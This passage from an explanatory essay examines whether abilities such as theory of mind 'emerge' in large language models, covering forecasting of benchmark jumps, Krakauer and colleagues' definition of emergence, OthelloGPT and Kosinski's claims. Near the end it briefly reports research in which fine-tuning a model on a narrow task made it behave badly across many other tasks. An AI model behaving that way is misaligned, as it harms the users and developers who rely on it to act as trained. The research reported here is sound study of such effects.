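These margins are useful but short. According to Snell and colleagues, OpenAI has made predictions 1,000 times ahead, though only for abilities that had already started to improve. The larger OpenLLaMA models already existed, so these were tests on known results rather than forecasts. The team did make one real forecast, for a difficult programming benchmark on which all three LLaMA 2 models solved fewer than 0.2% of the problems. They predicted that a larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data would begin to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA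 2 has 70 billion.

Snell and colleagues found that performance on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed flat and then rose even under a continuous measure, as Du and colleagues had found with other exam questions, so all-or-nothing scoring does not explain every case. But Snell and colleagues could predict where the rise would begin, so a sharp change isn't necessarily unpredictable. Wei and colleagues' definition combines sharpness and unpredictability because it considers only extrapolation from the scores of smaller models. Someone who does more than extrapolate from those scores may be able to predict further ahead.

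The experiments also suggest how false-belief scores could have jumped between GPT versions of the same estimated size. Post-training may have reduced the amount of training on text that a model needed before it could do the task. The comparison is imperfect because Snell and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the task being tested, while OpenAI's instruction tuning was much more general. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there.

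### Emergence as a new organization inside the model

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that most of this debate is about the wrong thing. In other sciences, it argues, a property is emergent if it allows a simpler description of a system that leaves out most of its parts and still predicts its behavior. For example, fluid dynamics uses properties such as mass and pressure to predict how water flows, without tracking individual molecules. The change to the simpler description need not be sudden or surprising.

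They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- Adding more components produces a new organization with a simpler description.
- A system reorganizes rapidly at a critical point, as water does when it freezes.
- A system compresses information and uses the compressed form.
- It finds a new set of basic elements in which to encode regularities.
- It can use what it learned on one task to solve different ones.

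On this view, a jump in scores is weak evidence of emergence. A computer program may not work until someone adds its last line, but nobody would say that its function emerged at that moment. Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish systems whose order comes from simple parts, such as crystals, from those that absorb it from a complex environment, such as brains and language models. Showing emergence in the second kind requires examining the system's internal workings as well as its behavior, because training may have built the behavior in piece by piece.

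The best-known example Krakauer and colleagues discuss is OthelloGPT, a small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, but others have argued that this is a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Krakauer and colleagues also see only weak evidence that the model uses the representation to choose moves. They are more impressed by a study in which a language model's loss fell unusually quickly as it acquired an internal representation of syntax.

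Theory of mind fits Krakauer and colleagues' definition of emergence well, at least in people. They describe everyday psychology as a successful simplified theory, since we can often predict what someone will do from their beliefs and desires without knowing anything about their neurons. For theory of mind to have emerged in this sense in GPT-4, the model would need an internal representation of what Sam believes, and that representation would have to determine its answers across many different stories. Nobody has shown this for the models Kosinski tested.

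Kosinski thinks that theory of mind could arise as a by-product because human writing is full of beliefs, including false ones. By contrast, Krakauer and colleagues argue that the more information about the world language already contains, the weaker a claim of emergence becomes, because the model may simply have absorbed it. Both can be right, since an ability can be unintended and still consist of many patterns copied from text. Their definition doesn't refute Kosinski or Wei and colleagues, who use "emergence" differently, but it sets a standard that test scores can't meet.

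Some researchers have adopted a similar standard. In a revised version of their survey, Berti and colleagues ask whether a simple internal mechanism tracks the ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behavior, and whether one can predict the behavior from the mechanism without knowing the details of the network. They think some discontinuities survive a change of metric, but an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Researchers have begun to provide this internal evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 that Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested in this way.

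### Will other abilities follow?

If theory of mind appeared in language models without anyone planning it, other abilities might too. This extension of Kosinski's argument relies only on the by-product sense of emergence, so it would hold even if every ability grew slowly and people had plenty of time to notice it.

The theory-of-mind case partly supports the idea of spontaneous emergence. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored above chance on false-belief tests before any post-training, although part of its improvement came from a growing tendency to name the object's original location. GPT-4 did much better, but outsiders don't know enough about its training to say what was planned.

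Even a clear example would show only that unplanned abilities are possible, not which ones to expect. Kosinski's explanation, however, covers only abilities that help a model predict human writing. Webb and colleagues give the same explanation for the ability to draw analogies, which are common in ordinary language. They call the model's ability "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence" and see no reason to think it would have developed without human text. On this account, the abilities most likely to emerge unplanned are other things that people already do in writing.

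New abilities are not guaranteed to appear. The model text-davinci-003 had beaten students on the Digit Matrices, but when Webb and colleagues asked it how to move gumballs between two bowls with a cane, a cardboard tube and other objects, it mostly proposed elaborate plans that made no mechanical sense. Successes attract more attention than failures, so a list of abilities that have "emerged" will make the next one seem more likely than it is.

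The evidence for unplanned effects is better when researchers control the training. Berti and colleagues describe work in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task made it behave badly on a wide range of other tasks. In such experiments, researchers know what they trained the model to do, so they don't have to guess at a developer's intentions. They can also compare the model with the same model before fine-tuning.

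People sometimes use the inference as a warning that new abilities could arrive without notice. That warning also depends on abilities emerging sharply and unpredictably, and the theory-of-mind case doesn't establish either.
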